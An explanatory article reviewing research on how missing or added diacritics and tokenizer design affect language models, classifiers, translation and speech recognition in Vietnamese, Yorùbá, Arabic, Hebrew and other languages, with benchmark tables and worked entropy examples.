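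Typing on an English keyboard is the closest test of missing marks, because it turns Turkish *ş* into *s* and leaves Italian vowels without accents. The drops of 0.16 and 0.18 are less than half the headline figure for diacritics. They come from languages where each model had 15 billion tokens of training text and a missing mark seldom makes a simple quiz question unclear. Yorùbá has far more ambiguous words and far less training text, so its losses could be larger. The test does not include Yorùbá, Vietnamese, Hebrew or any South Asian language.

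The ranking of tokenizers is less reliable than the averages. With 40 questions per language, each original question counts for 2.5 percentage points. The Llama-3.2 version was trained three times from different random starting values, and its drop on diacritics was 0.44, 0.54 and 0.56. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference more than half as large as the 0.22 gap between the best and worst tokenizers.

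TokenMonster had the lowest average drop across all types of change, 0.17, even though its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text. The paper suggests that TokenMonster splits the same word more consistently than other tokenizers do. Another possible reason is that it separates marks from letters and ignores characters missing from its vocabulary. It splits *ineğin* into *ine*, *g*, *i* and *n*, with no token for the mark on the *ğ*. If the model never receives the marks, leaving them out should not affect it. This would fit its drop of −0.04 for Turkish typed on an English keyboard, but not its drop of 0.21 for Italian, which was slightly worse than average. However, TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76%.

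### Styled characters and NFKC

Some users write in circled, superscript or double-struck letters, which have their own code points. On English questions in such characters, 13 of the 14 *TokSuite* models had average drops between 0.58 and 0.67. The other model, which uses XGLM's tokenizer, had an average drop of 0.09 because NFKC normalization removes the styling before the model receives the text.

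The price is that a model with this tokenizer cannot tell that a user wrote in circled letters, and it cannot write them itself.

NFKC does not protect against changes to diacritics, because it keeps accents. On English words decorated with accents, such as *Pÿthøñ*, the XGLM version's drop was 0.63, slightly above the average of 0.60. On the Farsi and Chinese diacritics tests, its drop was 0.49, also above average.

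### Does a larger model cope better?

The researchers also trained the Llama-3.2 version at three sizes. In the table below, "noise" means typing errors, misread scans and similar damage to text in languages other than English.

| Parameters | Accuracy on original questions | Average drop, all changes | Diacritics | Keyboard and romanization | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78% | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
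| 1 billion | 87% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 93% | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The largest model answered more questions correctly and was much more robust to noise, but its accuracy dropped about as much on diacritics as the smallest model's did. *TokSuite* concludes that tokenizer design matters more than model size or training length.

Its own tests of published models make that conclusion less certain for diacritics. The Qwen3 base models, released in 2025, have smaller drops on diacritics as they increase in size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters: 0.44, 0.42, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. A 30-billion-parameter version that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time had a drop of 0.33. The model that the researchers trained with Qwen-3's tokenizer had a drop of 0.42. Qwen3-14B lost about half as much with the same tokenizer, after much longer training on different data.

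Llama models show the opposite pattern, with accuracy drops of 0.22 at 1 billion parameters, 0.36 at 3 billion and 0.47 at 8 billion. But the smaller models answered fewer of the original questions correctly, so they had less accuracy to lose. Together, these results leave open whether greater size and longer training make a model more tolerant of unfamiliar marks.

Most of the models in these tests are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The tests also use multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how spelling affects longer answers. No *TokSuite* results appear to exist for any 2026 frontier model.

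### Unusual splits of the same text

Adding or removing marks changes both the characters and how the tokenizer splits them. Researchers can separate the two effects by leaving the text alone and changing only the split. In the toy vocabulary above, the tokenizer always turns *ojo* into token 7, but *oj* + *o* and *o* + *j* + *o* spell the same word. These alternatives, called non-canonical tokenizations, can occur when a prompt ends mid-word and the model must continue it.

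In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions coped remarkably well with such splits in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (July 2026) tested 27 languages on six tasks and found that this tolerance varied substantially between languages, models and tasks. Stronger models were not necessarily more tolerant, and the results depended partly on how finely the tokenizer normally splits a language.

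The evidence therefore supports the claim for English but not for languages in general. It also shows that splitting can matter even when no information is missing, so a Yorùbá word split into unfamiliar pieces may cause errors even with all its marks in place. The size of that effect has to be measured for each language and model.

### What African-language text costs

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a language that needs more tokens costs more to use. *The African Language Tax* compared 20 African languages with English on translations of the same sentences, mainly with 11 tokenizers. Its main measure is the premium, which divides the average number of tokens per word in a language (its fertility) by the English figure:

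premium = tokens per word in the language / tokens per word in English

The median premium was 1.88 with GPT-5's tokenizer. Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, had a premium of about 7.4, and text in the West African N'Ko script reached 8.92. Every African language had a premium above 1 with every tokenizer in the main comparison. Gemma 4's tokenizer had the lowest average premium, at 2.38, compared with 3.31 for GPT-4's.

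According to the paper, a premium of 8.92 means that a response in N'Ko costs almost nine times as much as one in English and takes about nine times as long to generate. By the same calculation, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds only about 11% as much N'Ko text as English text, so a chatbot loses the start of a N'Ko conversation much sooner.

These calculations treat the premium as the number of times more tokens a language needs to express the same meaning, which is correct only if both languages use the same number of words. Suppose an English sentence has 20 words at 1.2 tokens each, or 24 tokens, and its translation has 26 words at 2.4 tokens each, or about 62. The premium is 2, but the translation uses 2.6 times as many tokens. Yorùbá tends to use many short words, so its premium may understate the difference. Zulu expresses more meaning in long words, so its premium may overstate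 it. Dividing the total tokens in the translation by the total in the original would avoid the problem.

The study compares languages, not spellings, so it does not show how much of the cost comes from diacritics. The effect on a single word can be large. In the toy example, *ọjọ́* takes four tokens and *ojo* takes one. Users can save money by leaving out the marks, but this makes the text more ambiguous.

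### More tokens do not always mean worse understanding

Some evidence suggests that a model may understand a language less well when the tokenizer splits its words into more pieces. When Meister and colleagues compared 54 tokenizers within each language, models whose tokenizers used more tokens per word generally predicted the text less well. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text also made predictions worse in all 31 languages they studied.

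Part of the reason is that developers limit training to a fixed number of tokens. If a language needs more tokens per sentence, the model trains on fewer sentences. For the 30 languages other than English, models whose tokenizers had left the language out typically trained on 18% less text in it. Meister and colleagues tried four ways of adjusting for the amount of text, and the link between compact tokenization and better prediction remained statistically significant in only one. A high token count may therefore do harm more by reducing the amount of text the model learns from than by making each word harder to process.

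Fewer tokens can even accompany worse results. In one experiment, the languages with the least model-training text received the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text. Tamil, which received the largest share, then needed 38% as many tokens per word as before, but the model's predictions of Tamil worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, about 70 times the largest improvement from NFC in the same study.

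The researchers tested several explanations. Because the Tamil text was more compact, the model trained on fewer Tamil tokens, and correcting for this removed about a third of the loss. Using fresh text instead of repeating the same documents removed about half. Very rare tokens accounted for at most 14%. Even tokens that were in both vocabularies and about equally common in training took 1.61 times as many bits with the new tokenizer. The researchers suspect that the model memorized the few contexts in which it saw the longer Tamil tokens, but their experiments do not establish the cause.

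Four of the tokenizers were trained on a much wider range of languages than the models were. Compared with similar tokenizers without that extra coverage, they made predictions worse by an average of 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte across 183 languages that the models had not deliberately trained on. Adding tokens for marked Yorùbá words would probably not help much either, unless the model also trained on marked Yorùbá text.

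Token counts are also a poor guide when comparing different models. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, GPT-4's tokenizer split Arabic words most finely, but the model came second of seven at forming Arabic words from invented roots. GPT-4 is also much larger than most of the other models, so the result shows only that fine splitting does not prevent good performance. The more tightly controlled *TokSuite* experiment found no significant relationship between tokens per word and tolerance of changed spelling. ByT5's tokenizer averaged 5.79 tokens per word and mBERT's averaged 1.54, but the models using them had similar average performance drops of 0.22 and 0.24.

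A change in spelling can also cause errors without adding any tokens. *TokSuite* reports that 6 of the 14 models answered a question about the number of days in a week incorrectly when "week" was replaced with "weak", although both words have their own tokens. Removing the marks from *ọjọ́*, which leaves *ojo*, can have the same effect.

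## Vietnamese and Yorùbá: required marks that go missing

Standard Vietnamese and Yorùbá spelling requires diacritics, but people often type without them. Without the marks, different words can end up with the same spelling, as when *ọjọ́*, *òjò* and *ojo* all become *ojo*. In information theory, entropy measures the remaining uncertainty about which word the writer meant.

### Measuring the doubt

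Adelani and colleagues list five Yorùbá words that share the unmarked spelling *ede*. Two of them are *èdè* "language" and *edé* "crayfish". The other three, which have dotted vowels, are the words for "trap" and "balcony" and the name of a Nigerian town. In an invented example, half of all uses of *ede* in a collection of text might mean "language", a fifth "crayfish" and a tenth each of the other three.

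| Meaning of *ede* | Probability *p* | −log₂ *p* | *p* × (−log₂ *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Crayfish | 0.2 | 2.322 | 0.464 |
| The town | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.332 |
| Trap | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.332 |
| Balcony | 0.1 | 3.322 | 0.332 |
| **Entropy** | | | **1.96 bits** |

In symbols, where *M* is the marked word and *u* is the unmarked spelling:

H(M | U = u) = −Σ p(m | u) log₂ p(m | u)

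A choice between four equally likely words has an entropy of 2 bits, so *ede* on its own leaves almost that much uncertainty. A spelling with only one possible reading has an entropy of 0. The average entropy of all unmarked spellings, weighted by how often each occurs, is the conditional entropy H(M | U), which measures how uncertain a typical word is once its marks are removed.

Entropy is more informative than a count of possible readings. A spelling with two equally common readings has an entropy of 1 bit, but if one reading accounts for 99% of uses, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Orife's finding that 32% of distinct unmarked Yorùbá forms have several readings therefore doesn't show how often a reader would be in doubt.

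Context usually lowers the entropy. Suppose the rest of the sentence always shows whether the topic is speech. In half of all cases it is, so *ede* must mean "language" and the entropy is 0. In the other half, "crayfish" has a probability of 0.4 and the other three meanings 0.2 each, which gives 1.92 bits. The average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.92 = 0.96 bits, about half the original figure. A reader who always picks the most likely meaning would be right 70% of the time instead of 50%.

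More specific context helps more. If a recipe raises the probability of "crayfish" to 0.97 and leaves 0.01 for each of three other meanings, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. Context lowers entropy on average, but an unhelpful sentence can raise it. If the sentence makes all five meanings equally likely, the entropy rises to 2.32 bits.

A model may not need to identify every word to complete its task. A program that sorts messages into "food" and "education" has to distinguish crayfish from language, but it may not matter whether it can distinguish a trap from a balcony. If *Y* is the correct answer to the task, then:

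H(Y | unmarked text) ≥ H(Y | marked text)

This holds because anyone who has the marked text can delete the marks, so the marked text contains at least as much information as the unmarked text. An ideal reader could therefore never do better without the marks, but a real model can if it learned mostly from unmarked text. A model that rarely saw unmarked text in training can also do much worse without the marks than the lost information would explain.

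### Vietnamese classifiers without marks

*On the Use of Machine Translation-Based Approaches for Vietnamese Diacritic Restoration* (Pham, Pham and Le-Hong, 2017) gives a Vietnamese sentence that has two very different readings without its diacritics. *Co ay rat dam dang* means "she is very capable" if the last two words stand for *đảm đang*, but "she is very lustful" if they stand for *dâm đãng*. Both readings are grammatical, and a short message might not show which one the writer meant.

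Vietnamese has so much ambiguity of this kind because some of its marks change the letter, as in *a*, *ă* and *â*, and others show the tone. It has six tones, one of them unmarked, so a plain *a* can stand for 18 combinations of letter and tone, while a plain *d* can stand for *d* or *đ*. *Dam* therefore has 36 possible spellings and *dam dang* has 1,296, although few of them are real words.

*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of how missing marks affect Vietnamese classification. It covers four "decision models", which choose from a list of labels instead of writing an answer. JEV is a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers. LAYA Multilingual, GLiNER2.5-multi-Decide and Quyet-1.0-Small are open models with about 300 million parameters each. The researchers gave the four models no training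 examples for the tasks.

The test had 13 settings drawn from 12 datasets. The tasks included identifying the topic of student feedback, recognizing emotions, detecting hate speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers made three altered versions of each test text: one without marks, one with typing errors and one with slang spellings, such as *ko* for *không* "not". In the unmarked version they also changed *đ* to *d*, as Vietnamese writers do when they omit marks.

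The table below shows average macro-F1 scores, which give every label equal weight, for the 12 settings that all four models could handle. Quyet accepts at most ten labels, so it could not run on a task with 28.

| Model | Score on original text | Marks removed | Typing errors | Slang | Decisions that changed without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 69.4 | −9.51 | −3.07 | −1.10 | 19.57% |
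| Quyet | 54.1 | −15.47 | −4.54 | −0.47 | 40.60% |
| LAYA | 44.6 | −13.77 | −2.87 | −0.52 | 54.29% |
| GLiNER | 31.3 | −14.75 | −3.94 | −1.01 | 19.83% |

Removing marks was by far the most harmful change for every model. It also altered by far the most characters, 18.28% compared with 4.93% for typing errors and 2.14% for slang. For each 1% of characters altered, the models lost roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points from missing marks, 0.6 to 0.9 from typing errors and 0.2 to 0.5 from slang. This comparison is rough because losses may not grow in proportion to the number of changes, and some of the typing errors were missing marks. But it suggests that a missing mark does about as much harm as an ordinary typing error, and that unmarked Vietnamese is difficult mainly because so many marks are missing at once.

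Slang lowers accuracy only slightly on average, but it can cause serious errors when it changes a word as important as *không* ("not"). Ha and colleagues picked out 194 sentence pairs that differed only in a slang spelling of this word, a change of one or two letters. On these pairs, LAYA's accuracy fell from 67% to 45% and JEV's from 83% to 78%.

Without marks, JEV gave a different answer about one time in five. In 11.73% of cases a correct answer became wrong, and in 4.21% a wrong answer became correct. GLiNER changed its answers about as rarely, partly because it often gave almost every text the same label. When it sorted unmarked student feedback by topic, it labeled 3,164 of 3,166 comments "others".

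Scores fell in 47 of the 48 comparisons. The exception was LAYA's score for detecting customer complaints, which rose by 1.88 points. On the original text, LAYA had labelled 480 of 549 messages as non-complaints, when the correct number was 270. Typing errors raised its score on this task even more, because it then chose "non-complaint" much less often. Removing the marks may have helped in a similar way, by offsetting this bias without improving the model's understanding of the messages.

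### Hate speech without marks

Two of the datasets test how well models detect abusive language. ViHSD contains social media comments that are clean, offensive or hateful, and UIT-ViCTSD tests whether models can recognize toxic comments. The scores below are macro-F1.

| Model | ViHSD, original | ViHSD, no marks | UIT-ViCTSD, original | UIT-ViCTSD, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 59.7 | 43.6 | 70.1 | 61.9 |
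| Quyet | 16.4 | 10.4 | 68.7 | 52.9 |
| LAYA | 39.0 | 30.5 | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| GLiNER | 6.3 | 6.2 | 50.9 | 47.1 |

JEV was the best model on ViHSD, but removing the diacritics cut its score by more than a quarter. GLiNER's score barely fell because it was already very low. On the original text, it labelled 6,678 of 6,680 comments as hate. A moderator would need to know whether the additional errors were missed abuse or harmless comments labelled as hate, and macro-F1 does not distinguish between them.

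Comments without marks are already common enough to matter. Removing marks changed nearly every text in the other datasets but only 91.5% of the ViHSD comments. The other 8.5% had no marks to remove, probably often because the writers had left them out.

### Missing information or unfamiliar spelling?

Missing information cannot explain most of the larger losses. All four models read the same unmarked text. On vnNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the marks lowered JEV's score by only 3.46 points, to about 82, so the unmarked text still contained enough information to score at least that high. LAYA's score on the same test fell from about 71 to 39.

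A program by Pham and colleagues restored 97.32% of Vietnamese words correctly in news articles, which also suggests that context resolves most of the ambiguity, at least in that kind of text. Social media comments are shorter and offer less context, so more of the loss on hate speech may come from real ambiguity.

Much of the damage more likely occurred because the models had learned from too little unmarked Vietnamese. Removing marks changes the tokens of most words in a sentence at once, so the model cannot rely on familiar neighbouring words as it can with a single typing error. Ha and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require training the same model with different amounts of unmarked text.

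### What is known about chat models

These results do not show how well a chatbot would handle text without marks. The four models are specialized classifiers, and three of them are very small by current standards. Ha and colleagues compare them with general language models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, but only on the original text. JEV scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B on ViHSD, 59.3 against 57.6, but this doesn't show which model's score would drop more without marks.

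The closest test of Vietnamese chat models changes the dialect instead of removing the marks. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), speakers from six regions rewrote 400 standard Vietnamese questions and statements in their own dialects, without changing the correct answers. The researchers then gave both versions to ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

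The average score fell by 2.82 percentage points. The dialects spoken from Quảng Bình to Huế caused the largest loss, 6.17 points, while northern wording slightly improved the average. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 77.8% on standard Vietnamese and between about 76% and 78% on every dialect. A half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell from 41.0% to 31.8% on the hardest dialect.

The size of these losses can't be used to estimate the effect of missing marks, because dialect changes some of the words, while removing marks changes the spelling of nearly all of them. The wide variation between models is more relevant, because if it also holds for missing marks, a large chat model may lose far less than the small classifiers did.

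No published study appears to have compared a chat model's accuracy on the same Vietnamese questions with and without marks. The same is true of Yorùbá, except for refusals of harmful requests, which a later section covers. There also appear to be no such results for any 2026 frontier model.

### Yorùbá word vectors

The research on Yorùbá is older. Researchers have usually trained one model on text with marks and another on text without them, rather than giving unmarked text to a finished model.

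Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2019), in *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, studied word embeddings, an earlier language technology that gives each spelling a single fixed vector and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. At least six Yorùbá words, including those for "money", "hand", "business" and "broom", are spelled *owo* when unmarked. In unmarked text they all share one vector, a blend that fits none of them well.

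The researchers translated 353 English word pairs into Yorùbá and checked whether pairs that people judged similar also had similar vectors. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.6 million words with correct marks | 0.322 |
| The same, plus BBC news with poor marks | 0.302 |
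| All available text, mostly with correct marks | 0.391 |
| Facebook's ready-made vectors, from Wikipedia | 0.136 |
| Facebook's ready-made vectors, from Wikipedia and web pages | 0.073 |

Alabi and colleagues conclude that poorly marked text slightly harmed the vectors, but a difference of 0.020 on 353 pairs could easily be chance. When they also tried a method that gives individual characters their own vectors, adding the BBC text raised the correlation from 0.263 to 0.345. Facebook's vectors were clearly worse, partly because of missing marks but also because about 135,000 of the 150,000 words in the larger set were not Yorùbá.

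Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2020), in *The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained vectors on Yorùbá Wikipedia twice, first as it stood and then without marks. On a corrected version of the same list of word pairs, the correlation was 0.24 for the original text and 0.90 for the unmarked text. A method that also uses parts of words gave 0.45 and 0.60.

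A correlation of 0.90 is implausibly high, since Alabi and colleagues report only 0.78 for English vectors trained on far more text. The likely reason is that the test words had marks. Vectors trained on unmarked text have no entry for a marked word, and the evaluation software that Adewumi and colleagues used normally skips any pair containing an unknown word. The high score may come from only the few pairs that are correctly spelled without marks. Spearman's correlation for five pairs with no ties is always a multiple of 0.1, so scores of exactly 0.90 and 0.60 would fit a test of about that size.

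They also tried the test words without marks. The unmarked vectors again did better, but this test put the vectors trained on marked text at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would test each set of vectors with its own spelling. Wikipedia was also a poor source of marked text, because many of its Yorùbá articles have few marks. These experiments do not settle whether marks improve Yorùbá embeddings. The question also matters less for current language models, which adjust each vector to its context and can represent *owo* differently in a sentence about money and a sentence about hands.

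### Translating out of Yorùbá

Translation is a better test of whether context can replace the marks, because the system reads whole sentences. In 2021, Adelani and colleagues trained Yorùbá–English systems on three collections of translated sentences. Two were religious, with about 31,000 sentence pairs from the Bible and about 460,000 from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The third, MENYO-20k, was their own collection of news, talks and other everyday text, which supplied 10,070 pairs for training and 6,633 for testing.

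They trained most systems twice, once with marked Yorùbá and once with unmarked, and scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a translation shares more words and phrases with a human one.

| Training text | BLEU with marks | BLEU without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Jehovah's Witnesses and Bible | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| All three collections together | 14.0 | 14.0 |
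| Both religious collections, then MENYO-20k | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| mT5-base (2021), then MENYO-20k | 16.3 | 16.3 |

Once the training data included everyday text like that in the test, marks made no difference or slightly lowered the score. The paper suggests that marks help a system trained only on religious text, which may otherwise choose religious meanings too often. This is plausible, but the gain was only 0.3 points, about the same as the margin of error on each score.

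A system translating into English can use context to make up for the missing marks. If *ede* appears near a verb for speaking and the matching English sentence contains "language", the system can learn the connection without ever seeing *èdè*. The reader can then tell from the English spelling which meaning the translation uses.

This experiment does not establish that marks are unnecessary. First, a BLEU score of 14 is low, and a system that makes many other mistakes may not translate well enough to benefit from marks. Second, the unmarked systems had trained on unmarked text. The Vietnamese classifiers had not, and their losses were large. A system trained only on marked Yorùbá might also do much worse when a user leaves the marks out, but this experiment did not test that.

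### Writing Yorùbá

A system that translates into Yorùbá has to produce the marks itself. It can use context to choose the right word, but it cannot learn the spelling *èdè* if its training data contains only *ede*.

Training on a mixture of marked and unmarked text doesn't fully solve the problem. If 70% of the examples have *ede* and 30% have *èdè*, a system that always chooses the most probable spelling will write *ede* every time, even if it has learned the marked form.

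Adelani and colleagues asked four native speakers to rate 100 translations into Yorùbá from each of three systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The systems included Google's translation system of the time and one that the team had trained on carefully marked text and additional machine-translated sentences.

| System | Meaning preserved | Fluency | Correct diacritics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.69 | 3.74 | 1.74 |
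| Adelani and colleagues | 3.58 | 4.49 | 4.90 |

Google's translations preserved the meaning about as well as the other system's, but their diacritics were very poor and the raters found them less fluent. The BLEU scores, 3.7 for Google and 12.0 for the other system, were misleading because BLEU counts a word with a wrong mark as a different word. The raters could generally understand the sentences anyway. The wrong marks would be a more serious problem for a learner or for software that reads the text aloud.

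### Speech recognition

Speech recognition systems have the same difficulty, since they have to turn the tones in a recording into written marks. In *Tone in Yoruba ASR*, Olusanya (2026) trained and tested three existing models on about six hours of recorded sentences, using one set of transcripts with tone marks and one without.

The main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

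| Model | Word errors, with tone marks | Word errors, without tone marks |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small (OpenAI, 2022) | 65.70% | 37.90% |
| AstralZander/Yoruba_ASR | 76.90% | 47.52% |
| MMS-1B-all (Meta, 2023) | 85.08% | 50.27% |

Olusanya concludes that the models treat tone as noise. The figures show that the models were bad at writing tone marks, but not that the marks made them worse at recognizing words. Marked transcripts are harder to get right. If a model gets every letter of a ten-word sentence right but puts the wrong tone marks on three words, its word error rate is 30% against the marked transcript and 0% against the unmarked one.

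Scoring the same output with and without its marks separates errors in the letters from errors in the marks. Ogun (2026) did this for several models of Nigerian languages in *Sometin Beta Pass Notin*. For an existing Yorùbá model, the word error rate was 110% higher with the marks than without them. The rate with marks was 55.6%, so the rate without them must have been about 26%, which means that more than half of the errors involved only the marks.

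Ogun also trained new models on recordings in five languages spoken in Nigeria. The larger one, with 600 million parameters, had a word error rate of 39.94% on the Yorùbá part of FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, and 23.32% on Common Voice, which consists of recordings by volunteers. Some of the errors counted on FLEURS may be correctly spelled words, because many of its Yorùbá transcripts lack marks, according to Ogun.

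### Human readers

In experiments, marks have not always made reading easier for people. In *When marking tone reduces fluency*, Bird (1999) tested readers of Dschang, a tone language of Cameroon. Nearly all of them had attended classes on tone marking. They read texts with and without tone marks, then added marks to the unmarked texts. The marks made their reading less fluent and did not help them with ambiguous words. When adding marks, experienced writers were right 83.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 53%, which Bird describes as not much better than chance.

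A later project repeated the experiment in ten African languages, including Yorùbá. In Yorùbá, tone marks did not improve speed, accuracy or comprehension, and most participants were poor at adding them. In Ifè, a closely related language of Togo and Benin, the marks improved all three, and people added them more accurately than in any of the other languages.

Since the two languages are so similar, the difference probably comes from the readers' experience and not from the tones. The book on the project, *Tone Orthography and Literacy* (2021), reports that a community's experience of reading and a person's social background predicted performance better than the language or its spelling system did. It also suggests that full tone marking may help less educated readers more.

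This resembles the pattern in the models, where familiarity with a written form seems to matter as much as the information it contains. But the participants read whole texts, which gave them plenty of context, so the results do not show that a Yorùbá speaker would understand a three-word message equally well without marks. The experiments also concerned only tone marks, so they provide little evidence about text that lacks the dots as well.

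Pham and colleagues describe Vietnamese text without diacritics as difficult for people as well as machines, but no published experiment appears to have compared how well Vietnamese readers understand the same text with and without them.

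## Arabic and Hebrew: marks that are usually left out

Arabic and Hebrew are normally written without diacritics, unlike Yorùbá and Vietnamese, which are incomplete without them. Language models therefore learn Arabic and Hebrew mostly from unmarked text, and the main experiments test how adding the marks affects the models.

### What tashkīl and niqqud add

The Arabic letters *k-ā-t-b* can stand for *kātib* "writer" or *kātaba* "he corresponded". A mark below the *t* for a short *i* gives the first word, and a mark above it for a short *a* gives the second. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes marks like these, which identify the word, from marks that show grammar. For example, "a writer" is *kātibun* as the subject of a sentence and *kātibin* after a preposition. Word order usually makes the grammar clear, so readers need these endings less.

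Short words can be especially ambiguous. *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) gives four readings of the two letters *m-n*: *min* "from", *man* "who", *manna* "he granted" and *mannun* "a favour".

Hebrew has the same kind of homograph. The letters *ספר* can be read as *séfer* "book", *sapár* "barber" or *safár* "he counted". *ReNikud* (2026), which presents a program that predicts Hebrew pronunciation, includes a test sentence in which a man reads an interesting *ספר* while sitting at a women's *ספר*. Any Hebrew speaker will read the first as *séfer* and the second as *sapár*, here "hairdresser". With niqqud, the two words are written differently, as *סֵפֶר* and *סַפָּר*.

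Niqqud doesn't resolve every ambiguity. *Bíra* "beer" and *birá* "capital city" have the same letters and points, because niqqud does not normally show stress. Some points make no difference to modern pronunciation. In *Restoring Hebrew Diacritics Without a Dictionary* (2021), about 18% of the words that the program pointed wrongly would still have sounded right.

Adding niqqud can also change the letters. Unpointed Hebrew often has extra letters for vowels, and traditional pointed spelling omits some of them. *Medubár* "spoken of" is *מדובר* without points and *מְדֻבָּר* with them. Deleting the points from the second spelling leaves *מדבר*, which a reader would take for *medabér* "speaks" or *midbár* "desert". A researcher who strips the points from Hebrew text may therefore get misspelt words instead of ordinary unpointed spelling.

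### How often Arabic writers use the marks

Elgamal and colleagues collected Arabic text from six kinds of source and counted the marks.

| Source | Words with a mark | Lines with a mark | Marks per marked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 82.6% | 81.4% | 3.2 |
| Poetry | 53.8% | 81.2% | 2.1 |
| Novels | 5.6% | 50.8% | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT answers | 5.3% | 58.1% | 1.9 |
| United Nations documents | 1.4% | 15.6% | 1.2 |
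| News | 1.3% | 13.9% | 1.1 |

In news text, a word that has any marks typically has only one. Elgamal and colleagues assume that writers add it where readers might otherwise misread the sentence. ChatGPT sometimes added marks without being asked, and more than half of its lines contained at least one.

A model that does well on tests of news text may have had little practice with the spelling used in children's books, even though their language is simpler.

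### How marked words split into tokens

Inoue and colleagues studied nine models released between 2023 and 2025. They first measured fertility (tokens per word) on a sample from all six kinds of source. Each word appeared in three versions: without marks, with the marks its writer had used, and with full marks added by annotators.

| Tokenizer | No marks | Writer's marks | Full marks | Vocabulary entries with a mark |
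|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 92 |
| Jais (13B) | 1.9 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 7 |
| ALLaM (7B) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 954 |

Jais, a model built for Arabic, splits unmarked words into fewer pieces than GPT-4o does but splits fully marked words into many more. Only seven of its 84,992 vocabulary entries contain an Arabic mark, so it often has to represent a single mark as several bytes, and its tokens average less than one character each. With Jais, fully marked text takes almost five times as many tokens as unmarked text, compared with 2.6 times as many with GPT-4o.

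The figures for the writer's own marks would overstate their effect on an ordinary news story. When Inoue and colleagues removed those marks, the number of Jais tokens changed for 99.7% of the words, so nearly every word in the sample must have had at least one mark. In an ordinary news story, only 1.3% of words do. If marks raise the average for those words from 2.4 to 4.1 GPT-4o tokens, the average for the whole story rises only from 2.40 to about 2.42.

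Marks also change which tokens a model receives. Inoue and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two versions of a word share divided by the number that occur in either. The average similarity between unmarked and fully marked words was 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for ALLaM, even though ALLaM's fully marked words are the most compact of the nine models.

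Gorman and Pinter counted the tokens in one Hebrew sentence written with vowel points, and compared it with a verse of the Qur'an and a Spanish sentence.

| Sentence | LLaMA (2023) | mBERT (2018) | XLM-RoBERTa (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew with marks | 98 | 58 | 42 |
| Hebrew, marks deleted | 42 | 20 | 17 |
| Arabic with marks | 62 | 47 | 77 |
| Arabic, marks deleted | 28 | 12 | 26 |
| Spanish with marks | 63 | 61 | 57 |
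| Spanish, marks deleted | 62 | 60 | 56 |

Pointed Hebrew took 2.3 to 2.9 times as many tokens as unpointed Hebrew, an increase similar to that for fully marked Arabic in the larger study. Spanish accents added one token per sentence. These counts are only an illustration, because they come from one sentence per language and Qur'anic spelling includes signs that modern Arabic doesn't use. The mBERT count of 12 also makes the tokenizer look better than it is, because three of the stripped Arabic words became "unknown" tokens.

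### Three versions of every question

Inoue and colleagues then tested whether marks affect the models' answers. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: ArabicMMLU, with 14,455 questions from school exams; ArabCulture, with 3,482 questions about everyday culture in 13 Arab countries; and AraTrust, with 522 questions on trustworthiness. They tested three versions of each question: the original, one with all marks deleted, and one with a full set of marks added by software. The instructions were in English, and the models received no worked examples.

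The table shows average accuracy across the three benchmarks, weighted equally. The last column is the change from the original questions to the fully marked ones.

| Model | No marks | Original | Full marks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 60.9 | 60.7 | 57.7 | −3.0 |
| ALLaM (7B) | 63.5 | 63.6 | 58.9 | −4.7 |
| Jais 2 (8B) | 56.4 | 56.4 | 50.4 | −6.0 |
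| Fanar (9B) | 65.1 | 65.2 | 58.6 | −6.6 |
| Aya-Expanse (8B) | 59.8 | 59.9 | 53.3 | −6.6 |
| AceGPT-v2 (8B) | 53.8 | 53.9 | 46.4 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 58.3 | 58.4 | 46.0 | −12.4 |
| Jais (13B) | 59.8 | 60.1 | 47.6 | −12.5 |
| **Average** | **62.7** | **62.8** | **56.2** | **−6.6** |

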